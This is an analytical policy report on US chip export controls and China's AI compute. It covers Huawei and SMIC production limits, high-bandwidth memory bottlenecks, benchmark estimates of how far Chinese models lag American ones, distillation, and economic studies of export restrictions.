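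Some ratios, such as Rhodium Group's, include rented compute, and others don't. An American data centre that rents chips to a Chinese company would add to both sides of Rhodium's ratio.

| Estimate | What it compares | American advantage |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS | Chips owned at the end of 2025 | 3-fold |
| Rhodium Group | Compute in the US against all compute available to Chinese firms in 2027, without stricter enforcement | 6-fold |
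| ServerNews, citing IFP | Compute for training, 2026 | 16-fold |
| IFP | Compute produced in 2026, without exports or smuggling | 21- to 49-fold |
| Epoch AI | Compute in the chips Nvidia and Huawei make in 2026 | 26-fold |

Narrower comparisons can give even larger gaps. In testimony to Congress in June 2026, Feith cited an IFP estimate that Huawei would produce compute equal to 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips in 2026, against 6.89 million for the United States. The American figure is 43 to 111 times larger, partly because the estimate compares one Chinese company with the whole American industry.

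CSIS argues that national chip totals are not decisive, because China only needs enough chips in one place for one laboratory to keep up. It thought China could already match the 100,000-chip clusters then in use, and might also match American clusters as they grew to 500,000 chips or more. Huawei's own facilities show little sign of this so far. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images and public documents to study Huawei's flagship AI site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China. They estimate that it has about 7% of the compute of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, and expect it to stay far behind until at least 2028. Tencent's contract with Oracle suggests that some of the largest clusters available to Chinese companies have been abroad, where the rental rule now applies.

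### Rhodium's scenarios for 2027 and 2030

Rhodium Group's scenarios are more useful than a single ratio for judging the restrictions, because they vary American policy and Chinese production separately. Besides the strict enforcement described earlier, Rhodium considers a transactional scenario, in which President Trump makes a deal that lets Chinese companies rent American compute, but only through large American cloud providers. Rhodium thinks smuggling and unregulated renting must be stopped in both scenarios. The table shows the resulting compute gap.

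| Policy | 2027 | 2030, Chinese output grows slowly | 2030, Chinese output grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |
| Transactional | 7 | 5 | 3 |

Strict enforcement leaves Chinese firms in 2030 with less than a third of the compute they would have had under the transactional policy if Chinese chip output grows slowly, and three-fifths if it grows fast. These figures assume that the American total is the same under both policies. So by the end of the decade, Chinese chip production matters about as much as American policy.

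The table treats Chinese output as independent of the policy, which is doubtful because a restriction protects Chinese chipmakers from competition. If that protection turns slow growth into fast growth, strict enforcement and the transactional policy would both lead to a gap of 5 in 2030. The restriction would still have widened the gap in 2027, but the effect would not have lasted to 2030.

The doubling in 2027 looks somewhat optimistic compared with IFP's figures. Strict enforcement would remove the 2.8 million rented H100-equivalents. If smuggled chips kept their 22% share, it would also stop about 900,000 more from arriving during 2027, though the million or so already in China would stay. China would then have 5.1 million instead of the expected 8.8 million, which would widen the gap 1.7-fold. To double the gap, ending H200 licences would have to keep out another 700,000 chips. That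 seems a lot to expect, because Nvidia's licensed sales had already stopped by November.

Enforcement also needs people. 정 reports that the United States had eight export-control officers abroad in 2025, will have 20 by the end of 2026 and plans for 65 a year later if Congress pays for them. Rhodium considers a muddle more likely than either of its scenarios, because it expects fear of Chinese retaliation and the changing influence of technology executives on the White House to keep Washington from committing fully to either course.

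### Printing circuits without extreme-ultraviolet machines

How fast Chinese chip output can grow depends on several manufacturing steps, beginning with lithography. SMIC cannot buy extreme-ultraviolet machines, which use shorter-wavelength light to print finer patterns. Instead, it uses older deep-ultraviolet machines and splits each fine pattern into several coarser ones, printed one after another. Each added exposure takes machine time and has to line up precisely with the earlier ones. CSIS notes that SMIC reached the 7-nanometre class of chip this way in 2022, well beyond what experts had thought possible. The number in a class name no longer measures any part of the chip, but a lower number means smaller transistors.

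SMIC's best process in mass production now fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, according to Epoch AI. The TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits 224 million. SMIC's next process should increase density by about 20%, but TSMC is also improving, and Epoch AI expects TSMC's density to stay close to twice SMIC's through 2030.

The obvious way around a density limit is to make larger dies, but yield then falls quickly. If defects land at random on a wafer, the share of dies without any is

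Y = e^(−DA)

where A is the area of the die and D is the number of defects per unit of area. Epoch AI gives the example of a Huawei phone processor of 137 square millimetres with a yield of 70%. At the same defect density, an 800-square-millimetre die, close to the largest that a lithography machine can print, would have a yield of only 12%.

The formula probably explains why Huawei used smaller dies in its newest chip. The Ascend 950 has two dies of about 400 square millimetres, while the older 910C has two of about 665, so the new chip has less silicon and is slower at some kinds of arithmetic. At the defect density in Epoch AI's example, the smaller die would have a yield of about 35% and the larger one about 18%, so each wafer would give Huawei about twice as much usable silicon. Real yields may be higher, since a designer can switch off a faulty part of a die and sell the rest.

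Even at these yields, SMIC seems to have enough wafers for Huawei. A wafer holds around 140 of the smaller dies, so a 35% yield gives about 50 good ones, enough for 25 chips at two dies each. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.07 million Ascend 950s in 2026, which would take about 3,600 wafers a month. SemiAnalysis put SMIC's capacity at 7 nanometres and below at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called this estimate conservative. Phone processors and other designers' chips take much of that capacity, but even if Huawei lost half its dies in later steps, it would need only about an eighth of the 2026 total.

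### Memory as the present bottleneck

Huawei is mainly short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked DRAM dies placed beside the processor. Thousands of short connections let it supply data far faster than ordinary memory. Until recently, Huawei relied on foreign stacks. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million of them, enough for 1 to 2 million Ascend chips, before the United States restricted HBM in December 2024. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

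CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is trying to replace foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In the forecasts that Epoch AI uses, CXMT devotes 30,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2026, up from 5,000 a year earlier, and reaches 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. Its technology is about two generations behind the leaders', and a chip takes about five months to finish once work on the wafer begins. Of Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026, only about 240,000 will have Chinese-made HBM. Another 510,000 will use foreign HBM, either stockpiled or smuggled. The remaining 750,000 are a version of the Ascend 950 with a slower kind of memory, which could come from CXMT. This version is best at processing a user's prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic but less memory traffic than generating the answer.

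From these figures, Epoch AI forecasts that with only Chinese-made HBM, Huawei could produce about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. That is hardly more than the 880,000 it will make in 2026 with foreign parts. But the forecast leaves out the version with slower memory. If we include it for 2026, chips whose memory could come from China amount to about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 2% of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei obtained ten times as much smuggled HBM as Chinese suppliers could provide in 2028, it would reach only 11% of Nvidia's output.

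The bottleneck should shift from memory to processors as CXMT expands. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese makers, and its chips do 2.7 times as much arithmetic per gigabyte of memory, so its total computing power is almost 200 times as large. In 2028 the memory gap falls to 11-fold, but the gap in arithmetic per gigabyte grows to 9-fold, which leaves a total gap of about 100-fold. China can therefore solve most of its memory problem and remain far behind, because Nvidia's processors keep improving while SMIC's barely do.

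Huawei compares better with Nvidia on memory bandwidth, which often limits how fast a model runs. Measured this way, its output with Chinese HBM grows from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028. The shortage may therefore ease sooner for companies that run models for users than for those that train the largest models.

### Packaging and software

Packaging joins the dies and memory into one working chip. Huawei plans to quadruple the speed of its chips between the Ascend 950 and the Ascend 970, which it expects to ship in late 2028. SMIC's next process contributes a factor of only about 1.2, so the remaining factor of 3.3 must come mostly from larger dies or from more dies in each package. Larger packages can fail in more ways during assembly, and each failure wastes more good silicon and scarce memory.

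Chinese packaging companies have decades of experience with foreign customers, and most of the machines for bonding two dies face to face fall outside the export controls. Huawei hopes to stack processor dies, which would fit more transistors into the same area without finer printing. It is starting with phone chips, which are small and run cool. If one die in eight works, as in the 800-square-millimetre example, only about one untested pair in seventy has two good dies, so the dies must be tested before bonding. Huawei does not plan a stacked Ascend chip until 2030, about two years after Nvidia expects to stack its own, denser dies.

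Huawei also links more chips together, with up to 8,192 in its newest system compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. This can make up for some of the weakness of each chip, but distant parts of the system communicate more slowly than neighbouring ones, and Huawei has not published the measurements that would show how well the system performs despite this. McGuire estimates that even with very high production, Huawei could make only about 600 of these systems by the end of 2027.

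Software determines how much of a chip's theoretical speed a developer gets. DeepSeek's researchers found that Huawei's Ascend 910C achieved about 60% of the performance of Nvidia's H100, although its specifications suggest about 80%. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and went back to Nvidia. Nvidia's CUDA software has improved over many years as demanding customers found its faults, and Huawei's equivalent, CANN, has had far fewer such customers.

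A restriction gives CANN, Huawei's software for its Ascend chips, more users. Chinese developers who can't get Nvidia chips have to make Ascend chips work, and because many of them publish their methods, Huawei can learn a lot from their problems. Software may be the part of self-supply that a restriction helps most, because improving it takes users and engineers, while better processors and memory also require machines that the controls keep out.

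### Huawei's share of Nvidia's output

McGuire's December 2025 estimate for the Council on Foreign Relations combined Huawei's and Nvidia's published plans with assumptions about volume. In his aggressive case, Huawei makes 800,000 chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, but its total computing power is only about 5% of Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. In his median case, with half as many chips, the share starts under 3% and falls to 1% by 2027.

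A year later, we can check part of this. Epoch AI's figure of 800,000 for 2025 matches the aggressive case, which McGuire described as double the highest public estimate. Its figure of 1.5 million for 2026 is midway between his two cases. His median case therefore underestimated Huawei's factories, or at least its stockpiles, by a wide margin. Yet Epoch AI estimates the 2026 share at just under 4%, which is what McGuire expected in the aggressive case, and even at the extremes of its uncertainty range the share is no more than 6%. Nvidia is so far ahead that large errors about Huawei's volume hardly change the conclusion.

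### When China could supply itself

Forecasts of China's self-supply differ partly because they measure different things. By number of chips, China may already meet about half its needs. China Money Network expects 3.5 million chips from Chinese designers in 2026. About 2.5 million of these are made in China, where demand is more than 5 million. But many of these chips are weak, and some contain foreign memory or dies from the stockpile.

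Forecasts of performance give later dates. McGuire estimated that if China bought 3 million H200s in 2026, it would acquire more compute that year than its own factories could make in any year before 2028 or 2029. SemiAnalysis was more optimistic about Huawei, calculating that SMIC's advanced capacity could in principle produce tens of millions of Ascend dies a year, enough to meet a large share of domestic demand. Epoch AI later made a more pessimistic forecast based on memory supply instead of wafer capacity. Memory is the better guide for the next two years, since a processor is of little use without it.

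The range of estimates becomes very wide by 2030. Epoch AI considers an optimistic case in which China's memory makers increase their HBM output 18-fold from the end of 2026. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That is more than the total stock IFP expected Chinese companies to have at the end of 2027, so in 2030 China could maintain roughly today's scale of use without American chips. Huawei's output would still be 12% to 18% of what Nvidia will probably make in 2028. The case assumes that China's total DRAM capacity reaches 2 million wafers a month, although some of the higher forecasts are for 1.4 million.

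Full independence would also require Chinese lithography machines. CSIS cites reports that Huawei was testing an extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) prototype and aimed to make 5-nanometre chips with it in 2026 and mass-produce them in 2027. Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese EUV machines to have an effect until after 2030. At the end of 2026, SMIC is still making its best chips with older lithography machines, which suggests that the reported schedule was too ambitious. Even a prototype that can print a few wafers needs much more development before it can run continuously in a factory.

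### Whether the restrictions brought self-supply forward

China was building its own chip industry before the controls of October 2022. It set up its first national chip fund in 2014, and a year later its *Made in China 2025* plan aimed for 70% self-sufficiency in core components and materials by 2025. CXMT was founded in 2016, and Huawei announced its first Ascend chips in 2018. Most of this also came before the United States put Huawei on its trade blacklist in 2019. The timing does not support the strong form of the claim, common among critics of the controls, that they pushed China into building its own chip industry.

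China may still have tried harder afterwards. The national chip fund raised about 139 billion yuan in its first round, 204 billion in its second (2019) and 344 billion in its third (2024). The second round was 47% larger than the first, and the third was 69% larger than the second. Growth sped up, but not sharply, and the second round may itself have been partly a response to American pressure on Huawei.

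The change is clearer in who buys Chinese chips. Epoch AI examined 130 notable Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 and found that developers had trained over 90% of them on Western hardware. Despite years of official support for Chinese chips, the best customers still preferred Nvidia. Many now use Ascend chips for at least some of their work, and they probably would not have done so this soon if they could have bought all the Nvidia chips they wanted.

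But Beijing could have forced the change itself. IFP expects it to maintain demand for Chinese chips through procurement rules and limits on foreign chips in critical infrastructure, whatever Washington does. In 2025, McGuire thought China was almost certainly refusing the H20 as a negotiating tactic to get better chips. If so, China should have welcomed the H200. It bought some but also restricted their import, which fits IFP's view better.

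The restrictions have probably changed what Huawei's chips contain more than how soon China will have enough of them. The 910C used TSMC dies and South Korean memory. With continued access to both, Huawei would be making many more chips today, though with fewer Chinese-made parts, so China will probably have to wait longer for enough Chinese-designed chips to supply its AI industry. But losing that access also gave SMIC and CXMT a guaranteed customer, so China will probably produce an entirely home-made AI chip in volume sooner than it otherwise would.

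For the next year or two, selling China more Nvidia chips would also do little to hold Huawei back. Huawei can sell every chip it makes, and its output is limited by memory, so IFP argues that American chips would add to China's total instead of replacing Chinese ones. For now, then, a ban on chip sales reduces China's compute without giving Huawei much extra practice at making chips. This changes once CXMT's memory is plentiful, perhaps in 2028 or soon after, because Huawei could then make a chip for each order that Nvidia can't fill.

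## Benchmark comparisons of American and Chinese models

Benchmarks give a rough idea of what Chinese developers have done with their compute, which can itself be roughly estimated from chip counts. Recent estimates put the best Chinese or open models one to ten months behind the best American ones. The estimates differ mostly because analysts measure the lag in different ways, and none directly measures the delay caused by compute restrictions.

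### How test scores become months

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, and its result is usually the percentage that a model gets right. Percentages are hard to convert into time, because ten points on one benchmark can represent far more progress than ten points on another. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) deals with this by estimating the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together. scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains that the index uses item response theory, a method common in educational testing. In its usual form,

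expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the capability needed to score 50% on the benchmark, and s is how sharply scores rise with capability. Epoch AI chooses the values that best reproduce all the known scores, so it can compare models that took different tests.

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1. A model with an index score of 150 gets half of it right, and one that scores 158 on the index gets 69%. With a slope of 0.3, the stronger model would get 92%. If the difficulty were 110, both models would get at least 98% and look almost identical.

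Epoch AI calculates the lag from index scores. For each day, it takes the best Chinese model and finds the last date on which the best American model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It reached 14 months in May 2024, just as a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. Every model at the frontier in those three years was American. SemiAnalysis got a similar result for late 2024 with a simpler comparison. It averaged scores on several benchmarks and found that DeepSeek V3 matched GPT-4o that December, seven months after GPT-4o came out.

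Small changes in the method can move the result by months. On 1 December 2025, the best Chinese model in Epoch AI's data was Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, with 145.3 points. OpenAI's o3, released on 16 April, had 146.8. Epoch AI treats scores within one point as equal, so no Chinese model had yet matched o3, and the lag was seven and a half months. With a threshold of 1.5 points, the lag would have been less than six months. Both thresholds are small compared with the uncertainty in Qwen3-Max's score, which ranges from 139.8 to 153.2.

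### Recent estimates

Most of the newer estimates measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters, so anyone can download and run them. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed, so this lag is a reasonable proxy for how far Chinese models are behind American ones.

Epoch AI measured the open-weight lag on its index, the ECI, for the first five months of 2026. scaling01 measured Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 on its release day, 16 July, using both the ECI and an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used Artificial Analysis scores to place Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model in early December.

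*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, covers hacking skills. Epoch AI produced its own cybersecurity estimate in October, which is listed on its *Open-weight models* page. *How far behind are open models?* compares nine public benchmarks with eight private ones, whose questions are not available to developers.

| Estimate | Test | Lag in months |
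|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | ECI | 4 |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| scaling01, July 2026 | ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | about 3 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 |

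It is also unclear whether the lag is growing or shrinking. Epoch AI's estimate of the average open-weight lag has risen slightly from the three months it found for January 2023 to October 2025. AISI found that the lag in cybersecurity, which was between six and ten months for most of 2025, had narrowed.

### Why the estimates differ

The measured gap depends heavily on the test. By scaling01's calculation, Kimi K3 was about a month and a half behind on the Artificial Analysis index and about five months behind on the ECI. The Artificial Analysis index gives 58% of its weight to agents and short coding problems, at which Kimi K3 is strong. The ECI accounts more for each benchmark's difficulty. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old. Trend lines fitted to the Artificial Analysis index show Chinese models overtaking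 American ones in late 2027, while those fitted to the ECI show no crossover.

Raschka's three-month estimate also comes from Artificial Analysis scores. If the two indexes differed by as much in December as in July, Kimi K3.1 Pro would be six or seven months behind on the ECI. This is a rough extrapolation, but it would bring his estimate close to Epoch AI's figure for cybersecurity.

Developers can also train a model on tasks that resemble a public benchmark, which raises its score faster than its general ability. This probably explains much of the difference between the public and private benchmarks in the table. Epoch AI also says that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, so its own estimate of four months may be too low. That estimate counts an open model as having caught up unless the older model is significantly better. If the open model had to score strictly higher,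 the estimate would be six months.

Unreleased models are another reason to think the true lag is longer. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, and selected organizations got the model on 7 April. Anthropic released Fable 5, which has almost the same index score, on 9 June. On scaling01's trend line, Chinese models reach that level on 7 March 2027. If they do, the lag will be about nine months from the release of Fable 5, 11 from the limited release of Mythos Preview, and more than 12 from its first internal use. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, but scaling01 thinks American companies spend longer on safety testing.

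An estimate of the lag also depends on the day it is measured. Suppose a Chinese model is five months behind at release and its successor arrives six months later. By Epoch AI's method, the lag grows by a day each day in between, so it reaches 11 months and averages eight. Epoch AI's seven-month figure is an average over all days, whereas scaling01 measured Kimi K3 on its release date, when the lag is shortest.

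Finally, open-weight models and Chinese models are overlapping but different groups. Qwen3-Max, for example, is Chinese but closed. Meta's Llama 3.1, one of the strongest open models of 2024, was American, which probably helps explain why the open-weight lag up to late 2025 averaged three months while the Chinese lag averaged seven.

### What Chinese developers expect

Researchers at DeepSeek estimated in October 2026 that their lag could grow to nine months, from between three and six, if they completely lost the ability to distil American models, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). Several news outlets reported the figure in late November. The forecast is about distillation, though headlines such as that of Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, mention it together with export controls.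 Nine months would still be shorter than the 12- to 24-month lead that Anthropic projects.

The estimate can be compared with Gan's catch-up model, in which a follower's long-run lag is inversely proportional to the rate of diffusion. If losing distillation increased DeepSeek's lag from six months to nine while its own research continued at the same speed, distillation would account for a third of what it gains from American developers. An increase from three months to nine would put the share at two-thirds. Other kinds of diffusion, such as published methods and staff who change jobs, would supply the rest.

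Other developers describe problems with both distillation and chips. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, failed to finish GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter, who said that better safeguards against distillation had partly caused the delay and that the rental rule could now push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. In the meantime, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets it match models three or four times as large, so the chip shortage may be encouraging more efficient methods.

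Moonshot seems to depend more directly on rented chips. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive for developing Kimi K3. The News International reports that Moonshot recently cancelled a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. Without overseas compute, Moonshot expects the interval between its major models to double to a year. A model that was five months behind at release would then be 17 months behind by the time its successor arrived. The average lag would be 11 months, compared with eight in the earlier example. China's overall lag would grow less if other Chinese companies released strong models in between.

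Most of this testimony comes from anonymous insiders, and companies have a reason to blame American rules when a model is late. The remarks about distillation are somewhat more believable, because developers gain little by admitting they depend on their competitors' models.

### How distillation affects the comparison

A developer that distils a stronger model sends it large numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The developer can also have the stronger model grade the new model's work. Both methods use research and computing that the stronger model's developer has already paid for, so the second developer needs to run fewer experiments.

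Chinese developers appear to do this on a large scale. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models that it linked to suspected distillation by Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, according to The News International. At 2,000 tokens each, these exchanges would total about 400 billion tokens. That is 4% of the 10 trillion in the training example at the start of the report, but a model probably learns much more per token from a strong model's worked solutions than from ordinary text.

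The same month, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation. *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the agencies advised American developers to secretly alter their answers to distillation requests. That could do more damage than blocking an account, because the Chinese developer might train on bad answers without noticing.

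Distillation hides the delay caused by the chip restrictions only to the extent that the restrictions made Chinese developers rely on it more. They would probably distil American models even if they could buy all the chips they wanted, and this would shorten their lag with or without restrictions. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) offers some evidence that the restrictions did increase this reliance. It describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. Reuters found increasingly sophisticated methods and presents them as part of an effort to offset the chip restrictions.

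American companies tightened their defences against distillation in the same months that Washington restricted renting compute, so if the lag grows in 2027, either measure or both could be the cause. The tighter defences were already part of the reason GLM-5.5 was late.

### From a lag to a delay

The delay caused by a restriction is the observed lag minus the lag that would have existed without it. We can't estimate that second lag from the period before October 2022, because the ECI data begin in January 2023. All of the index's data on Chinese models therefore come from a period when some form of American control was in place.

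The controls also took a long time to affect which chips developers used, because developers could keep using the A800s and H800s they had bought before October 2023. After a developer gets chips, it still has to install them, run experiments, train a model and test it. Smuggled and rented chips made up part of the shortfall. Benchmark results from 2024 and 2025 therefore provide little evidence of what a well-enforced restriction would do, and results from December 2026 provide almost none about the effect of the November 2026 rental rule.

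Differences in capital could explain much of the lag too. In the AI Futures Project's figures, discussed earlier, more expensive chips account for only about a quarter of a predicted nine-month lag, and lower spending accounts for the rest. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026*, Nathan Lambert argues that the long-term course of open models depends more on economics than on ability, because developers need revenue to pay for further investment. But a shortage of compute can itself limit capital, because a company without enough chips to serve its customers earns less, and investors may be unwilling to finance a data centre that it can't fill.

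Differences in training compute suggest that other factors have made up for much of the chip shortage. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, with 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations. Its estimate for GPT-5, which it labels speculative, is 6.6 × 10²⁵, almost 16 times as many. At 12-fold annual growth in effective compute, this ratio implies a lag of 13 months, but the measured lag was less than seven months on the day Kimi K2 Thinking came out. Lambert, quoted by the website 4o4-ai, was also surprised that closed models had not pulled further ahead, given how much more compute their developers had.

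Distillation, better methods, training for particular tests, or growth faster than 12-fold a year may each account for some of the difference. At 50-fold growth, the predicted lag would be 8.5 months, close to the measured lag. We can't tell from the lag alone which explanation is right.

The same data suggest that most of the shortage lies outside the final training run. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from April 2026, took 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Ten thousand H200s, about 0.2% of the compute that IFP attributes to Chinese companies, could do that in four weeks. Most of the rest belongs to other companies or is used for other work. The estimate leaves out the chips DeepSeek needs for experiments and for serving customers. Still, this fits RAND's argument that a country short of compute can protect its best model and let the shortage fall on the rest of its industry.

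### Whether a small lag means the restrictions failed

Kimi K3, one of the models critics often cite as proof that the controls don't work, was not built under a complete restriction. Moonshot reportedly used chips abroad, and *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* (Yu, 2026) describes allegations that it also gained access to export-controlled Nvidia hardware. If these reports are right, Kimi K3 shows that enforcement was weak, but not that Moonshot could have done as well without the chips.

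A small lag does limit how long the delay can be, though. If China would not have been ahead of the United States without the controls, the delay can't be longer than the lag. In that case, by scaling01's ECI estimate, the controls delayed Kimi K3's level of capability by at most about five months. A delay of a year would mean that Chinese developers would otherwise have been about seven months ahead, which seems unlikely given how much more American companies spent. The limit applies only to the best model and to the rules as they worked until mid-2026, so stricter enforcement could still produce a longer delay.

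### Whether a lasting lag means they worked

Developers with free access to American chips have also stayed behind the frontier, which weakens some supporters' inference that China's lag since 2023 shows the controls are working. The French company Mistral is not subject to the controls, but its Medium 3 model scored 134.9 on the ECI in May 2025, below the 139.3 that DeepSeek's R1 had reached in January. Raschka put Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, about six months behind the frontier in December 2026, twice as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

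These companies are imperfect comparisons, since Mistral is much smaller than Alibaba and Amazon may care less about having the best open model. But they show that ordinary differences in money, staff and strategy can produce a lag as long as China's. Even if the lag is steady, compute restrictions could be causing a growing delay that is offset by Chinese developers catching up for other reasons.

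### Data that would help to separate the explanations

The rental rule may provide better evidence, because it affects start-ups that rent their chips far more than companies with large data centres at home. Suppose both groups are five months behind when the rule takes effect, and a year later the start-ups are nine months behind and the companies with data centres are seven. The two months that both groups lost would come from changes that affected everyone, such as better defences against distillation. The start-ups' two extra months would be an estimate of the rule's effect.

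The comparison would work only if both groups had been distilling to a similar extent and would otherwise have progressed at the same speed. The companies with data centres might rent chips to the others, which would make the rule's effect look smaller. With so few companies, one unusually good or bad model could change the result. Researchers would want several years of results from before the rule, and private tests that no developer could train for.

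Data on how much compute each company used for experiments, final training and serving customers would also help explain the lag. If a shortage of chips is the main problem, companies that lost more compute should fall further behind after a plausible delay, especially in abilities that take the most compute to develop. If distillation matters more, the lag should grow soon after American companies block it, even for developers with plenty of chips.

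*"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) focuses mainly on what would happen if American companies slowed down. It divides Chinese capabilities into those that come from China's own compute, talent and data and those that come from the United States, including through distillation, espionage and smuggled chips. Two Chinese models with the same lag could fare very differently during a slowdown. The developer of a model built mainly on distillation would have less and less to copy, while a developer relying on domestic research could keep improving its model and might pass its American rivals.

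## Statistical studies of industries cut off from foreign technology

Nobody can observe how China's AI models would have developed without restrictions. Economists estimate the effects of restrictions on other industries by comparing affected companies or regions with similar ones that were not affected. The results are more relevant to chipmakers than to AI developers, but they are the best evidence on whether cutting off a rival from foreign technology makes it a stronger competitor.

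### How the comparisons work

Most of these studies use difference-in-differences. Suppose restricted companies went from an average of 10 patents a year to 15, while similar unrestricted ones went from 8 to 11. The estimated effect of the restriction is the difference between the two gains, or 2 patents a year. The estimate is correct only if both groups would have gained the same number without the restriction. A comparison of Chinese start-ups that rent chips with companies that have their own data centres would work the same way.

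That is a strong assumption when a government has chosen which companies to restrict. The US Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign organisations that American exporters need a licence to supply, and many of the Chinese companies on it were listed because they are strong in a particular field. Huawei was already the world's largest maker of telecommunications equipment when it was added in 2019. In the example, the estimate shows a gain of 2 patents a year, but the restriction had no effect if the restricted companies would have reached 15 patents anyway, and it reduced their output by 2 a year if they would have reached 17. Researchers can check whether the two groups were growing at the same pace beforehand, but a government may know about plans that do not appear in past data.

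The comparison group, unlisted companies, may also react to the restriction. A company that fears being listed next may increase its own research, which makes the listed companies' response look smaller than it was. Because the method measures only the difference between the groups, the estimated effect also rises if listed companies hire engineers away from unlisted ones, even though China as a whole gains nothing.

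### Chinese importers after an American rule of 2007

*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) avoids some of these problems by using a list that the Commerce Department changed before it took effect. In 2006 the department proposed new licence requirements for 77 categories of goods that might help China's military. After a review it dropped 18 of them, and the rule took effect in June 2007 with the other 59. The study compares Chinese companies that had imported any of the 59 before 2007 with those that had imported some of the 18 but none of the 59. The rule therefore affected companies because of what they bought, not because Washington had singled them out.

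Using data on about 10,000 companies up to 2013, Liu and colleagues found that research and development spending rose by 49% in the restricted group relative to the comparison group, and patent applications by 41%. Applications related to the controlled products rose by 65%. Private companies accounted for most of the response. But the restricted companies' sales fell by 3.4% and their capital by 5.7%, so the extra research had not made up for what they had lost by 2013.

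The rise in related patents is the most reliable of these results, because it also appears when Liu and colleagues build the comparison in two other ways. The rise in R&D spending is less certain, because it is no longer statistically significant when they match each restricted company with one of similar size, growth and past research.

Liu and colleagues' estimate that the value of controlled goods bought from the United States fell by almost 90% is probably too high. A company that bought a single controlled machine in 2003 counts as restricted, though it might well have bought no more even without the rule. The comparison companies had bought none before 2007, so their purchases could not fall. The controlled products' share of China's imports from the United States did decline after 2007, which suggests that the rule had some effect.

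In the study, Chinese suppliers of the controlled products increased their related patents by 361%, from about two a year per 100 suppliers to about nine. Liu and colleagues had to identify the suppliers from tax invoices of 2014, seven years after the rule, so the data include companies that entered the business because of the rule and succeeded, but probably miss those that tried and failed.

### A model in which research rises and technology falls

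A company can do more research and still fall behind if it learns less from abroad. Ma, Wang and Zhu (2025), in *Trade War and Technology Rivalry*, include both effects in a model of the world economy. In simplified form, the new ideas that reach an industry are

new ideas = Σ (share of purchases from source i)^ν × (research output of source i)

summed over domestic and foreign sources. The exponent ν sets how much knowledge travels with goods. Ma, Wang and Zhu estimate it from the way patent citations between countries rise with trade. To separate cause from effect, they use changes in trade that had other origins, such as better air transport. Their main estimate is 0.31, which means that halving the share of purchases from the United States cuts the flow of American ideas by 19%. With their higher estimate of 0.51, the cut is 30%.

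They model US export controls as a 30% or 100% tax on exports to China in six industries with military uses. The table shows the long-run changes, with technology and R&D measured in the industry that includes chips, computers and other electronics.

| | 30% export tax | 100% export tax |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese technology | −2.2% | −4.6% |
| Chinese R&D | −1.2% | −2.5% |
| American technology | −0.1% | +0.3% |
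| American R&D | −1.1% | −1.0% |
| China's real income | −0.39% | −0.82% |
| US real income | −0.06% | −0.05% |

"Technology" here means the stock of ideas. With the model's values, a 2.2% smaller stock makes the Chinese electronics industry only about 0.4% less productive.

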